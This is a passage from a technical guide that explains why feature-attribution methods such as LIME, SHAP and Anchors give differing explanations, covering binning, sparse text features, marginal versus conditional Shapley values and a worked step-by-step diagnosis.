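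This doesn't make LIME more reliable, because its noise was larger to begin with. LIME's constant can also absorb a change in the model's output, while SHAP's scores must reflect it. For both methods, the median overlap between the top three features before and after binning was 100%, so someone who looked only at short lists of top features would probably have missed the change.

### Scores that cancel

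Changing the number of bins can reduce an important feature's score to zero. With five bins in the example, the middle bin runs from 3.2 to 4.8 and has a mean of 4. The means of the other four bins also average 4, so the feature scores zero for every value in the middle bin, however large its coefficient. Garreau and von Luxburg showed this effect with a linear model of ten features, where going from four bins to five moved all ten scores from clearly nonzero to about zero.

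In the default code, the kernel width can't bring a feature's score to zero for a linear model, but it could in an earlier analysis. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) weighted samples by their actual distance from the original instead of the number of changed bins. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, the second feature's score was about −4.1 at a width of 1 and about zero at a width of 0.53. They later attributed the difference mainly to the earlier paper's use of one mean and standard deviation for all bins. But the formula above holds for any bin means, so the distance-based weights are the more likely cause.

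For non-linear models, the kernel width matters in the default code too. On the wine data, one feature's score changed sign as Garreau and von Luxburg varied the width. A small model shows how this happens. Suppose the output is length × (sentiment − 4.5), with both features spread evenly from 0 to 8, and take a review with a length of 7 and a sentiment of 5. Its score for length is 4 times the weighted average of (sentiment − 4.5) over the samples. A narrow kernel mainly weights samples with a sentiment between 4 and 6, where this average is 0.5, so the score is close to +2. A very wide kernel weights all bins equally, so the average is −0.5 and the score is −2. The score is −1.51 at the default width and crosses zero at a width of about 0.56.

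Garreau and von Luxburg also state that all scores tend to zero as the width shrinks. This can't be true in general without a penalty, since their result for linear models doesn't depend on the width. The zeros in their plots probably come from the ridge penalty, which they kept in the experiments and which dominates when the weights are tiny.

### Rules and trees

Binning causes more trouble when a rule's threshold falls inside a bin. Suppose a model returns 1 if length is above 5 and 0 otherwise, with length again spread evenly from 0 to 8. The model's average outputs in the four bins are 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, so LIME gives every length between 4 and 6 a score of 0.5 − 1/3 ≈ +0.17. This positive score is misleading for a review of length 4.1, since the model returned 0 because the review was too short. SHAP gives that length a score of −0.375, and gives +0.625 to a length of 5.9.

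Garreau and von Luxburg found a different artefact when they used LIME to explain a regression tree. The tree was trained on a function of two features that is flat except for one bump. For points far from the bump but in the same bin on the first feature, LIME gave that feature a high score, even though the model was flat all around those points. LIME's weights depend only on how many bins differ, so a distant point that shares one bin with the bump counts as fairly close to it.

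A rule that returns 1 only when length and sentiment are both above 6 has the same problem. For a review with a length of 1 and a sentiment of 7, changing the sentiment alone can't affect the output, but LIME at the default width still gives sentiment a score of +0.22. Binning is only part of the cause. With all combinations of the two features equally likely in the background, sentiment's Shapley value is +0.09, because it also includes the effect sentiment would have in longer reviews.

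Garreau and von Luxburg expect such alignments to matter less with many features. They also proved that a feature the model ignores gets a score of zero, apart from noise, so binning can't cause a clearly nonzero score on an unused feature.

### Columns that are mostly zero

Most documents lack most words, so a typical TF-IDF column is mostly zeros. If at least three quarters of the values are zero, all three quartiles are zero. Seldon's *Source code for alibi_detect.utils.discretizer* shows a quartile procedure, similar to LIME's, that merges equal boundaries. This leaves two bins, one for zero and one for positive values.

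The bins are now unequal, and LIME samples each one in proportion to its frequency in the training data. With two bins, the score is still the coefficient times the difference between the bin means. Suppose a word has a coefficient of 2, occurs in 10% of documents and has an average TF-IDF value of 0.3 in those documents.

| Review | Tabular LIME | SHAP, training data as background |
|---|---|---|
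| word absent | −0.60 | −0.06 |
| word present, value 0.3 | +0.60 | +0.54 |
| word present, value 0.5 | +0.60 | +0.94 |

For an absent word, LIME's score is ten times SHAP's. If the word occurred in only 1% of documents, LIME's score would be a hundred times SHAP's, because it doesn't depend on how rare the word is. When a model has thousands of word columns, LIME's list can therefore consist mostly of words that the review doesn't contain, whereas the text version of LIME never lists such words. The scores of rare words are also noisy, since a word with a frequency of 1% would appear in only about 50 of 5,000 samples.

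The table's storage format can also change the explanation. scikit-learn's text vectorizers return a sparse matrix, which stores only the nonzero values. LIME doesn't bin sparse data. It changes only the words present in the review, drawing their values from a normal distribution that can produce negative numbers, which TF-IDF never does. It also multiplies sparse columns by their standard deviation, but divides ordinary columns by it. For a coefficient of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the score before the ridge penalty is 20 with sparse storage, but 0.2 with ordinary storage and binning turned off. Converting the matrix with `toarray()` before calling LIME switches it to the ordinary treatment and turns on binning unless the user disables it.

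### Why use bins at all

Ranges are easier to read than exact values. *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) compares "high sugar content" with "70g of sugar per 100g of a product" and suggests that the first is closer to how people think. Bins can also capture effects that a single slope can't. If a model's output is highest for reviews of medium length, a line through all lengths may be almost flat, but a bin for medium lengths can get a high score.

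Binning can also improve the surrogate's fit. In the census study, LIME's median R² was 0.545 without its own binning and about 0.62 with it. But binning worsens the fit for a linear model, which LIME's line can match exactly without bins. With four bins and equal weights, the surrogate for the feature spread from 0 to 8 has an R² of about 0.06 when the value lies in a middle bin.

Sokol and Flach mainly object that LIME uses the same bins for every input and then merges all the bins except the one containing the original input's value. After merging, a high score for medium length doesn't show whether short or long reviews would do worse. They recommend using a decision tree to place the boundaries where the model's predictions change. LIME's "entropy" option places boundaries using labels, so giving it the model's predicted labels has a similar effect. For the rule with a threshold of 5,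 a boundary at 5 would give the short review a score of −1 and the long one +1.

### Tests for binning

A condition such as "length > 4.00" in LIME's output means binning is on. Testing a linear model's log-odds requires LIME's regression mode, because its classification mode expects probabilities. Feature selection should also be off.

The first test changes one value and keeps everything else fixed. Going from 3.9 to 4.1 changes the LIME score in the example by 2.67 and the SHAP score by 0.2. Going from 4.1 to 5.9 leaves the LIME score unchanged and changes the SHAP score by 1.8. Recording the model's output at each step is useful because a rule with a threshold at 4 would produce a real jump there. Repeated runs on each side of the boundary show whether the jump is larger than the noise.

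The second test changes the number of bins. LIME offers ten bins as a built-in option and accepts custom ones.

| Value | 4 bins | 5 bins | 10 bins | Binning off | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | −1.33 | 0 | −0.44 | +2.31 | −0.1 |
| 4.1 | +1.33 | 0 | +0.44 | +2.31 | +0.1 |
| 5.9 | +1.33 | +2.00 | +2.22 | +2.31 | +1.9 |

With p equally full bins, LIME's score for a feature in a linear model is p/(p − 1) times the coefficient times (bin mean − overall mean). As the number of bins grows, p/(p − 1) approaches 1 and the bin mean approaches the feature's value, so LIME's score should approach SHAP's. If it doesn't, binning isn't the only cause of the disagreement. With the default four bins, the effect of binning can be checked by calculating the SHAP score with the bin mean in place of the value and the training average as the baseline, then multiplying by 4/3. If the result matches LIME's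 score, binning accounts for the whole difference.

The third test is to turn binning off with `discretize_continuous=False`, but the new scores need converting before they can be compared with SHAP scores. *LIMEtree* (2020) notes that a linear surrogate without bins conveys the importance of the raw features, which is a different question. For a linear model, each score is the coefficient times the feature's standard deviation (here 2.31), whatever the feature's value. This is why 3.9 gets a positive score in the table even though it is below average. Dividing the score by the standard deviation recovers the coefficient, and multiplying that by (value − average) gives the SHAP score, −0.1.

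## Words that occur together

Two explanations can still differ when their outputs, features and weights match, because some words tend to occur together. "Francisco" rarely appears without "San", and a restaurant review that contains "slow" usually contains "service" too. LIME, Kernel SHAP and Anchors ignore this when they choose which words to remove. In a review of 20 distinct words, text LIME keeps one word of any given pair and deletes the other in 35% of its samples. Anchors does this half the time to a pair outside the rule.

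As a result, the model has to score texts unlike any in its training data, which can make its outputs unreliable. A method that does take account of word groups can give credit to a word the model ignores, if that word predicts one the model uses. This can cause a large disagreement even on a linear model. It is easy to confuse this effect with interaction, but interaction is a property of the model. Here the dependence is between words in the documents, and the model can be perfectly additive. The phrase "not bad" can involve both interaction in the model and dependence in the documents.

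### Marginal and conditional values

To calculate Shapley values against a set of background documents, a method needs an output for every set S of known words, so it has to fill in the rest. Kernel SHAP uses the marginal value:

marginal value of S = average of f(S from the review, the rest from the document), over all documents

The conditional value is the same average over fewer documents:

conditional value of S = average of f(S from the review, the rest from the document), over the documents that match the review on S

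If S contains only "San", the marginal value takes the other words from all documents, most of which lack "Francisco". The conditional value takes them only from documents with "San", nearly all of which also contain "Francisco".

When the words are independent, the documents that match on S contain the same mix of other words as the whole collection, so the two averages are equal. Sarpong and Commey state that the two kinds of value agree only when the words are independent. For a particular model, a weaker condition can be enough, because dependence between two words that the model ignores does not affect either value.

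Suppose "San" and "Francisco" always occur together, in 20% of documents. The model adds 1 to the log-odds when "San" is present and ignores "Francisco". The review being explained contains both words.

| Words known | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| San | 1 | 1 |
| Francisco | 0.2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The marginal and conditional calculations give different values only when "Francisco" alone is known. The marginal calculation still takes "San" from all documents, a fifth of which contain it. The conditional calculation uses only documents that contain "Francisco", all of which also contain "San".

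With marginal values, "San" adds 0.8 whether it comes first or second, and "Francisco" adds nothing, so the Shapley values are 0.8 and 0. With conditional values, whichever word comes first adds 0.8 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.4, for the same total of 0.8.

A weaker association moves less credit from "San" to "Francisco". If only 60% of the documents with "Francisco" also contained "San", the conditional scores would be 0.6 for "San" and 0.2 for "Francisco". If only 20% did, which is the frequency of "San" across all documents, the scores would be 0.8 and 0 again.

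When both words have coefficients, credit moves in both directions. For a linear model and a pair that is independent of all other words, the credit that word A passes to word B is

½ × coefficient of A × (share of documents with B that contain A − share of all documents that contain A)

This can reverse a sign. Suppose "service" occurs in 40% of reviews and "slow" in 20%, and 80% of the reviews with "slow" also mention "service". It follows that 40% of the reviews with "service" contain "slow". For a review with both words:

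| | service | slow |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 0.3 | −2 |
| Marginal score | 0.18 | −1.60 |
| Credit passed to the other word | 0.06 | −0.20 |
| Conditional score | −0.08 | −1.34 |

"Service" has a positive coefficient but a negative conditional score, because finding it in a review makes "slow" more likely.

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with numerical features. The model includes the linear terms X₃ + 2X₄, where X₃ is −1 or 1 with equal probability and X₄ is normally distributed with mean X₃ and standard deviation 1. The model also contains a product of two other features, which are independent of X₃ and X₄ and don't affect the comparison. If X₄ is the first feature to become known, its marginal effect is 2x₄, but its conditional effect is 2x₄ plus the expected value of X₃ given x₄, because a high X₄ makes X₃ more likely to be 1.

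When both features equal 1, that extra term is 0.76. Averaging over both orders gives marginal Shapley values of 1 for X₃ and 2 for X₄, and conditional Shapley values of 1.62 for X₃ and 1.38 for X₄. The two methods rank the features in opposite orders, even though neither feature interacts with any other.

GRANITE reduces the disagreement by splitting the data into regions where the features depend less on each other, then explaining each prediction within its region. On hourly bicycle rentals, three levels of splits cut the gap between marginal and conditional effects of single features to 11–16% of its original size, depending on the model. In the two-word example, a single split on "San" would make the two explanations agree. But every document in the review's region would then contain "San", so the word's score would be zero, and the explanation would no longer show how this review differs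 from reviews of places elsewhere.

### Which value a tool computes

SHAP values can be either marginal or conditional. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional values, but Kernel SHAP returns marginal ones because it assumes that the features are independent. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), TreeSHAP offers both a marginal and a path-dependent version, and recent releases use the marginal one by default. The R package shapr estimates conditional values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, so two people can each follow what they consider standard practice and get different scores.

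SHAP's explainer for linear models can either account for correlations between features or ignore them, which is the marginal option. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes that sparse data supports only the marginal option, and scikit-learn's TF-IDF matrices are sparse. Someone who converts the matrix to a dense one and chooses the other option therefore also changes the question the explanation answers.

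The vocabulary is also inconsistent. "Observational" usually means conditional, and "interventional" usually means marginal, because the calculation sets some of the model's inputs directly. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead considers interventions on the real-world quantities behind the inputs, where changing one can change others. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) uses "interventional" in this causal sense and lists it separately from "marginal".

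LIME behaves like a marginal method here. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that tabular LIME gives a score of zero to features the model does not use. This holds even if an unused feature is strongly correlated with a used one, because LIME draws their values separately.

### True to the model or true to the data

The dispute began with an attempt to improve Kernel SHAP, which assumes that features are independent. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) argue that this assumption can give badly wrong explanations, even for a simple linear model. They think the value of a set of features should be the expected prediction given only those features. This conditional average is the best guess of the prediction in that it has the smallest expected squared error.

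Aas and colleagues tested several ways of estimating conditional values on simulated data. With a linear model of three equally weighted features, Kernel SHAP was less accurate than every alternative once the correlation between features exceeded 0.05. In a harder test with ten skewed features and a tree-based model, Kernel SHAP's average error was 1.18, compared with 0.20 for the best alternative. But they defined the true scores as the conditional ones, so Kernel SHAP, which estimates marginal values, was bound to do badly when the features were dependent. The tests show that their methods estimate conditional values well, but not that conditional values are the right ones to use.

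The choice can greatly change an explanation in practice. Aas and colleagues also explained a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. For one customer, the group of features that raised the predicted risk most under their method lowered it most under Kernel SHAP.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reply that estimating conditional values more accurately is the wrong way to improve SHAP. A model's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations between the things they describe. To measure the influence of one input, we should therefore set it by hand and let the others vary as they normally do. Setting the column for "Francisco" to 1 does not change the column for "San", so only the marginal calculation matches this experiment. Their main example is the two-word case with a frequency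 of 50%, where the unused feature gets a conditional score of 0.25.

A Shapley value can give "Francisco" a nonzero score even though the model never uses the word. The theory gives zero to a player who never contributes, but Janzing and colleagues explain that this rule applies to the values of the sets, and learning that "Francisco" is present changes the conditional value. The score is therefore a correct Shapley value for a game in which "Francisco" contributes.

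They show that, for a linear model, a marginal score is coefficient × (value − average), which anyone can check against the coefficients. The marginal score is therefore the right choice for finding out what the model computed. The conditional score is also correct, because someone who learns only that a document contains "Francisco" should raise their estimate of this pair's contribution to the model's output from 0.2 to 1.

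Conditional values have another advantage when the data can't determine the coefficients. Each of the following models adds 1 to its output for every document that contains "San Francisco", so they all give the same output on any real document.

| Coefficients (San, Francisco) | Marginal scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.8, 0 | 0.4, 0.4 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4 |
| 3, −2 | 2.4, −1.6 | 0.4, 0.4 |

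The marginal scores correctly reflect the differences between the three models. A reader who treats the last row as evidence about documents would conclude that "Francisco" is a negative word, which nothing in the data supports. The conditional scores prevent this mistake but don't show how the models differ.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, conclude that the choice between marginal and conditional scores depends on the purpose, and give an example for each. The first concerns loan applicants who want to know what they could change. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by marginal or conditional score, and set up to ten features to their averages in that order. Following the marginal ranking reduced the predicted log-odds of default far more. This result was nearly guaranteed,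 because setting a feature of a logistic regression to its average changes the log-odds by exactly its marginal score. Applicants still have good reason to want this information, and conditional scores can mislead them into changing something the model ignores.

The other example is a search for genes that affect how leukaemia patients respond to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a LASSO, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did, because they gave some credit to genes that the LASSO had dropped. Replacing the LASSO with an elastic net, whose penalty makes the model spread weight over correlated genes, had a similar effect with marginal scores. This replacement took seconds, whereas preparing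 the conditional calculation took six hours. Someone who wants to learn about the data can do better by changing the model than by changing the explanation method.

Conditional scores also depend on which unused features are scored. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model of mortality on four features, including waist circumference, and calculated the scores with and without a fifth feature, body mass index. Body mass index received credit even though the model never used it, and the other features' scores shrank. In text, the scored features could be the whole vocabulary. If k unused words always accompanied "San", each of the k + 1 words would get 0.8/(k + 1). With three such words, the score of "San", the only word the model uses, would fall from 0.8 to 0.2. Credit for unused features can still be useful, for example in an audit of whether a model depends indirectly on a sensitive attribute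 that its builders removed.

### Why odd texts do less harm to a bag-of-words model

Janzing and colleagues' experiment sets inputs separately, which produces combinations that never occur. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that this can mislead when features are highly correlated. It also describes a version that draws every absent feature separately, which makes the combinations even less realistic. The study's analysts still rated this version the clearest. For a linear model, it gives the same scores as the ordinary marginal version because only the features' averages matter.

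In a linear bag-of-words model, "San" contributes its coefficient whether or not "Francisco" also appears, so deleting one word doesn't change the other's contribution, even if the resulting text is odd. The deletion may expose coefficients that the data left undetermined, as in the table of three models, but they are the model's actual coefficients. Deleting words is less safe for models with interactions, even on bags of words. For example, a decision tree can contain a branch for documents with "San" but not "Francisco" that few or no training documents reached.

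Language models are more exposed because they process words as a sequence and have learned from fluent text. In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020), a sentiment classifier gave the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun." a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered this to 0.890, so the comma appears to support the prediction. Kim and colleagues attribute such drops to neural networks' lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs.

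### Filling the gaps with plausible words

Kim and colleagues' remedy, input marginalization, removes one word at a time and uses BERT to predict which words could fill the gap. It runs the classifier with each likely candidate, averages the outputs, weighted by BERT's probabilities, and compares the log-odds of that average with those for the original text. Across 500 explanations, words that annotators had tagged as neutral scored 0.053 on average, compared with 0.175 when a padding token replaced them.

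This is leave-one-out with a conditional reference, and it has the same drawback as conditional values, but in a stronger form. In the two-word example, if "San" were removed, BERT could restore it from "Francisco", so "San" would score close to zero even though it is the only word of the pair that the model uses.

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found this on real sentences in *Double Trouble*. BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997 in "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff". All other candidates together have at most 0.0003, so removing "hot" can change the averaged probability by at most 0.0003, whatever the classifier does with the word. The scores of such words stayed near zero even when Pham and colleagues replaced the classifier's final weights with random ones.

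Pham and colleagues also traced input marginalization's earlier success to the way Kim and colleagues had measured it. On film reviews, plain deletion scored better on a metric that deletes the highest-scoring words (0.424 against 0.473, where lower is better). Input marginalization scored better on a metric that replaces those words with BERT's suggestions (0.492 against 0.507). Pham and colleagues then removed the top-scoring words from the training data and retrained the classifier, so that it wasn't tested on texts unlike those it had learned from. Plain deletion did slightly better when they removed 10% of the words, and the other differences were not statistically significant.

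Plausible replacements may help more when a method removes many words at once. Pham and colleagues used BERT to fill the gaps in LIME's samples, which improved its results in the retraining tests but not its agreement with words people had marked as important. Anchors has a similar option, which Lopardo and colleagues tried on 50 restaurant reviews with a three-layer neural network. They measured the overlap between each anchor and the words ranked highest by the network's gradients multiplied by idf. The overlap averaged 0.83, similar to the result with "UNK", but using BERT took ten times as long and produced longer anchors. The anchors may be longer because BERT can insert a negative word where "UNK" would have added nothing, so Anchors has to keep more words in place to preserve a positive label.

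#### LIME-LLM

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to write the perturbed samples. For each text, the method chooses 20 different sets of words to mask. The language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main experiment, fills each set of gaps once and must leave all other words unchanged. It must preserve the predicted label in half of the samples and push the text towards a different label in the other half. LIME-LLM then fits a weighted linear model to the classifier's outputs, as LIME does.

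It requires the other words to stay unchanged, whereas LLiMe, an earlier method, lets a language model paraphrase the text freely. A paraphrase can change vocabulary, syntax and tone together, and a regression can't separate their effects on the output.

Mihaila and colleagues applied explanation methods to BERT classifiers on 150 texts, 50 from each of three datasets: SST-2 for sentiment, HateXplain for toxic language and CoLA for grammatical acceptability. They scored each method by how well it ranked the words that human annotators had marked above the other words. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking would score 0.5.

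| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP (partition version) | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM came first on all three datasets. Integrated Gradients did better than LIME-LLM on SST-2 and HateXplain by a second measure, which puts more weight on precision.

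The comparison with LIME is less convincing than it looks. LIME scored 0.255 on CoLA, where a method without any signal would score about 0.5, so it ranked the marked words systematically low. This contradicts the explanation by Mihaila and colleagues that broken sentences give LIME no signal. Reversing LIME's ranking would give 0.745 on CoLA and 0.664 on HateXplain, both better than LIME-LLM. A mix-up of classes could be the cause, because Mihaila and colleagues ran LIME with its default parameters, which explain the class numbered 1, while CoLA numbers unacceptable sentences 0.

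The evaluation also measures agreement with the words people marked, and the classifier may have relied on others. For a text of 20 or more words, 20 samples don't determine a unique linear model, so the scores depend partly on the regression's penalty.

#### New evidence in the replacement

A fluent replacement can itself affect the output. In a linear model on word presence, deleting a word lowers the log-odds by its coefficient, while replacing it lowers them by its coefficient minus that of the new word. In the three-word review, "slow" has a coefficient of −1. If the replacement is "quick", with a coefficient of +1, "slow" gets a score of −2. If the replacement is "late", with a coefficient of −1, "slow" gets a score of 0. Even a word with a coefficient of zero gets a nonzero score if its replacement has a nonzero coefficient.

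Input marginalization limits this by weighting each candidate word by its likelihood. One of BERT's candidates for the comma in Kim and colleagues' sentence was "not", which turns the text into "not great fun" and lowers the probability to 0.457. BERT gave it a likelihood of only 0.002, so it changed the average by about 0.001. LIME-LLM writes a single text for each set of gaps, so an inserted "not" would count in full. Half of its texts are meant to change the label, and for these the method prefers to mask words that already look important, such as strong sentiment words. The scores therefore partly reflect which words the language model treats as important. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-4.1 lowered the result on SST-2 from 0.681 to 0.578, so the choice of language model is one of the settings to check when two such explanations disagree.

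### Tracing a disagreement to a pair of words

The first step is to use the formula given earlier to calculate the credit that each word in the review would pass to every other word, which requires only the documents and the coefficients. The formula picks out pairs that occur together more often than their frequencies predict and that the model uses, whereas ranking pairs by raw counts would put "the" and "and" at the top. In the earlier example, the formula gives 0.06 and −0.20 for "service" and "slow". If the two explanations differ by much more than these amounts, dependence between the two words isn't the whole cause.

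The next step is to remove each word of a listed pair on its own, then both together, and record the change in log-odds each time. Removing "San" lowers the log-odds by 1, removing "Francisco" leaves them unchanged, and removing both lowers them by 1, so the single effects add up to the joint effect. If the model added 1 only when both words were present, each of the three removals would lower the log-odds by 1, and the single effects would add up to 2 instead of 1. Such a mismatch suggests interaction inside the model or length normalisation, either of which can occur whether or not the words occur together in the data. With a language model, if removing one word has a much larger effect than removing both, the broken phrase itself may also have disturbed the output.

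A full set of conditional values is hard to calculate for text because few documents match the larger sets of words. In a collection of 10,000 documents, four independent words that each occur in 10% of documents appear together in about one. Counting works for pairs, but larger sets need an estimate of how all the words depend on one another. One method from Aas and colleagues weights background documents by their similarity to the review. As its width setting grows, the weights become equal and the scores approach Kernel SHAP's. Calculating the scores at several widths therefore shows how much of each score comes from dependence between words.

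Adding up scores within groups is a simpler check. Aas and colleagues cluster features by rank correlation and report one total per cluster. If a pair of words is independent of all other words, its total is the same under marginal and conditional values. The total is 0.8 for "San Francisco" and −1.42 for the pair "service" and "slow". When two explanations give different scores to single words but the same totals to the groups, they differ only in how they divide credit within the groups.

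Checking which words the explanations disagree on can also help show whether dependence is the cause. Suppose a review has 30 distinct words, and four of them belong to strongly dependent pairs. If those four account for 80% of the total absolute difference between the explanations, dependence is a likely cause. If they account for about 13%, which is their share of the words, it probably isn't. Words with large scores tend to have large differences anyway, so the fairest comparison is with other words that have scores of similar size.

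For tools that use background data, a more direct test is to shuffle each column of that data separately and rerun both tools. Every word keeps its frequency but no longer tends to occur with particular other words. On a linear model's log-odds, marginal scores stay the same, while conditional scores move to the marginal ones, apart from estimation error. If one tool's scores move and the two tools then agree, dependence between words caused the disagreement.

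Shuffling doesn't help with tools that generate replacements, because the associations are inside the language model. For these tools, you can save the filled-in texts, set the columns of all inserted words to zero, and refit the explanation to the new outputs. With a linear model and no length normalisation, this turns every replacement back into a deletion, so any change in the scores comes from the inserted words.

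## Carrying out a full diagnosis and reporting it

Two explanations can differ for several reasons at once, and it is rarely possible to tell which from the scores alone. Knab and colleagues describe the same problem with LIME, where users can't tell which part of the process made an explanation unstable. To separate the causes, an analyst can match the settings of the two explanations one at a time and note how much of the difference remains after each change.

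### The order of the checks

1. Confirm that both tools call the same saved model and explain the same output for the same class.
2. Give both tools the same reference for an absent word.
3. Give them the same list of features, including any bins.
4. Run each tool repeatedly to measure its noise.
5. Refit both methods on the same weighted samples to compare their neighbourhoods.
6. Calculate how much credit passes between words that occur together.
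7. If one tool returns scores and the other a set of words, check each answer against its own definition.

The first three checks are quick, since they mostly involve reading settings and printing a few values. Their results determine how to interpret the later ones. Thackshanaramana found that models that predict alike can have different correct explanations, so comparing explanations across two models reveals little about the methods. Herbinger and colleagues are stricter, counting a difference as disagreement only if both explanations describe the same model behaviour and the same kind of feature influence.

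The check for noise comes after the check on features because the number of features affects how many samples a tool needs. It comes before the check on the neighbourhood because noisy curves can cross by chance when you vary the kernel width. Dependence between words comes next because it takes more work to test, and its predicted effect is easier to recognise once the other differences are gone. The form of the answer comes last because no setting can turn a set of words into scores. Someone who starts with the form may conclude that the tools answer different questions and miss that one of them explains the wrong class.

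A clear symptom can justify skipping ahead.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| The unaltered review gets different log-odds from each tool | different model, vocabulary or text preparation | load one saved model and text pipeline into both tools |
| Every sign is reversed | opposite classes | explain the other class |
| One tool's scores add up to a change in log-odds, the other's to a change in probability | different outputs | rerun one tool on the other's output |
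| Words missing from the review have scores | background data, or a tool built for tables | use a single row of zeros, or text LIME |
| A repeated word drops out of an anchor | separate occurrences as features | reduce the word to one occurrence |
| All scores shift by the same amount | a placeholder that the model reads | try a nonsense string |
| A score jumps as a number crosses a boundary | binning | change the number of bins |
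| Two runs of one tool differ as much as the two tools do | sampling noise | use all subsets, or more samples |
| A sign or ranking changes with the kernel width | neighbourhood | refit both methods on shared samples |
| Scores differ for two words but their total matches | words that occur together | shuffle the background columns |
| An anchor omits a high-scoring word | form of the answer | estimate the anchor's precision and recalculate the scores |

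Some symptoms have more than one possible cause. A test of a suspected cause is most convincing if the disagreement disappears when you remove that cause and returns when you restore it.

### Changing one setting at a time

Covert and colleagues tested this approach by combining six ways of removing features with five ways of summarising their influence, which gave 30 explanation methods for one model of census income. They explained 256 predictions and compared methods that differed in only one of the two choices. Replacing removed features with default or uniformly random values gave very different explanations from the other four ways of removing them. Among the ways of summarising influence, Shapley and Banzhaf values gave relatively similar explanations.

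It can be hard to change only one thing. Turning off LIME's `bow` setting makes it treat each occurrence of a word separately, but also makes it replace removed words with a placeholder instead of deleting them. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* gives a less obvious example, an experiment that rounded ages before they reached a fixed model. For Kernel SHAP, this changes the reference as well as the age being explained, because it is exactly equivalent to explaining the original model on the rounded age against a background of rounded ages. The equivalence doesn't hold for LIME, because it still draws its samples from the unrounded ages. This difference is one of several possible reasons why SHAP's scores changed more than LIME's, and the experiment couldn't separate their effects.

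When two causes interact, the share of the disagreement that each one explains depends on which you change first, even if both changes are clean.

### A worked diagnosis

Suppose two analysts explain the review "Good, friendly, slow" with the model used throughout:

L = −1 + 3 good + 1 friendly − 1 slow

In explanation A, "good" scores 3, "friendly" 1 and "slow" −1. In explanation B, they score 0.117, 0.121 and −0.116. "Good" scores much higher than "friendly" in A but slightly lower in B.

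Both analysts used exact Shapley values for the same three words, so noise, features, weights and the form of the answer can't be the cause of the disagreement. Their settings differ in two ways. A explains the log-odds and deletes absent words, while B explains the probability and fills in absent words from a background corpus, using marginal values. In that corpus, 80% of the documents contain "good" and none contain "friendly" or "slow". Each of the two settings has two options, so there are only four combinations to calculate.

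| Reference | Output | good | friendly | slow | Share of "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deletion (A) | log-odds | 3 | 1 | −1 | 60% |
| background | log-odds | 0.6 | 1 | −1 | 23% |
| deletion | probability | 0.585 | 0.164 | −0.137 | 66% |
| background (B) | probability | 0.117 | 0.121 | −0.116 | 33% |

The last column shows the absolute score of "good" divided by the sum of all three absolute scores. This makes the rows comparable even though log-odds and probabilities have different units. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* uses the same normalisation whenever it compares the sizes of SHAP and LIME scores.

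Changing the reference alone lowers the share of "good" from 60% to 23% and moves it from first place to third, behind both other words. Changing the output alone keeps "good" first and slightly raises its share, so the probability scale partly offsets the effect of the reference.

The offset comes from "friendly" and "slow". The background reduces the score of "good" to a fifth of its value on both scales, because the word is already present in four out of five documents. The scores of "friendly" and "slow" stay the same on the log-odds scale but shrink on the probability scale, because "good" is usually present and moves the model to a flatter part of the logistic curve.

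The total change in the share of "good" is −27 percentage points, but there are two ways to divide it.

| Order of changes | Due to the reference | Due to the output |
|---|---|---|
| reference, then output | −37 | +10 |
| output, then reference | −33 | +6 |
| average of both orders | −35 | +8 |

The last row is a Shapley value computed over settings instead of words. Using it is a convention, so it's better to report the range as well. Here, in both orders, the reference lowers "good" and the output raises it again slightly.

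Raw scores would give a much less stable answer. The score of "good" falls by 2.883 between A and B. Changing the output accounts for 84% of that fall if you change it first, but only 17% if you change the reference first. Neither percentage means much, because the calculation subtracts a probability from a log-odds value.

A full grid doubles in size with each two-way setting, so seven settings give 128 combinations. Changing each setting alone, once starting from A and once from B, takes at most 14 extra runs. If a setting has about the same effect from both starting points, the order in which you change it probably matters little. If some settings' effects differ, you can run the combinations of just those few.

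### What to do with the remaining difference

Once the settings account for the difference, the choice of explanation still depends on what a person wants to know. A shows how deleting a word would change the log-odds, and B shows why this review has a higher probability than the corpus average.

A report on a logistic regression may not need to choose between the two explanations, because readers can calculate every row of the four-way table from the constant, the three coefficients and the corpus frequencies. Publishing these numbers is therefore more informative than publishing either explanation. This works less well when thousands of words have nonzero coefficients, but readers can still check the few words in dispute.

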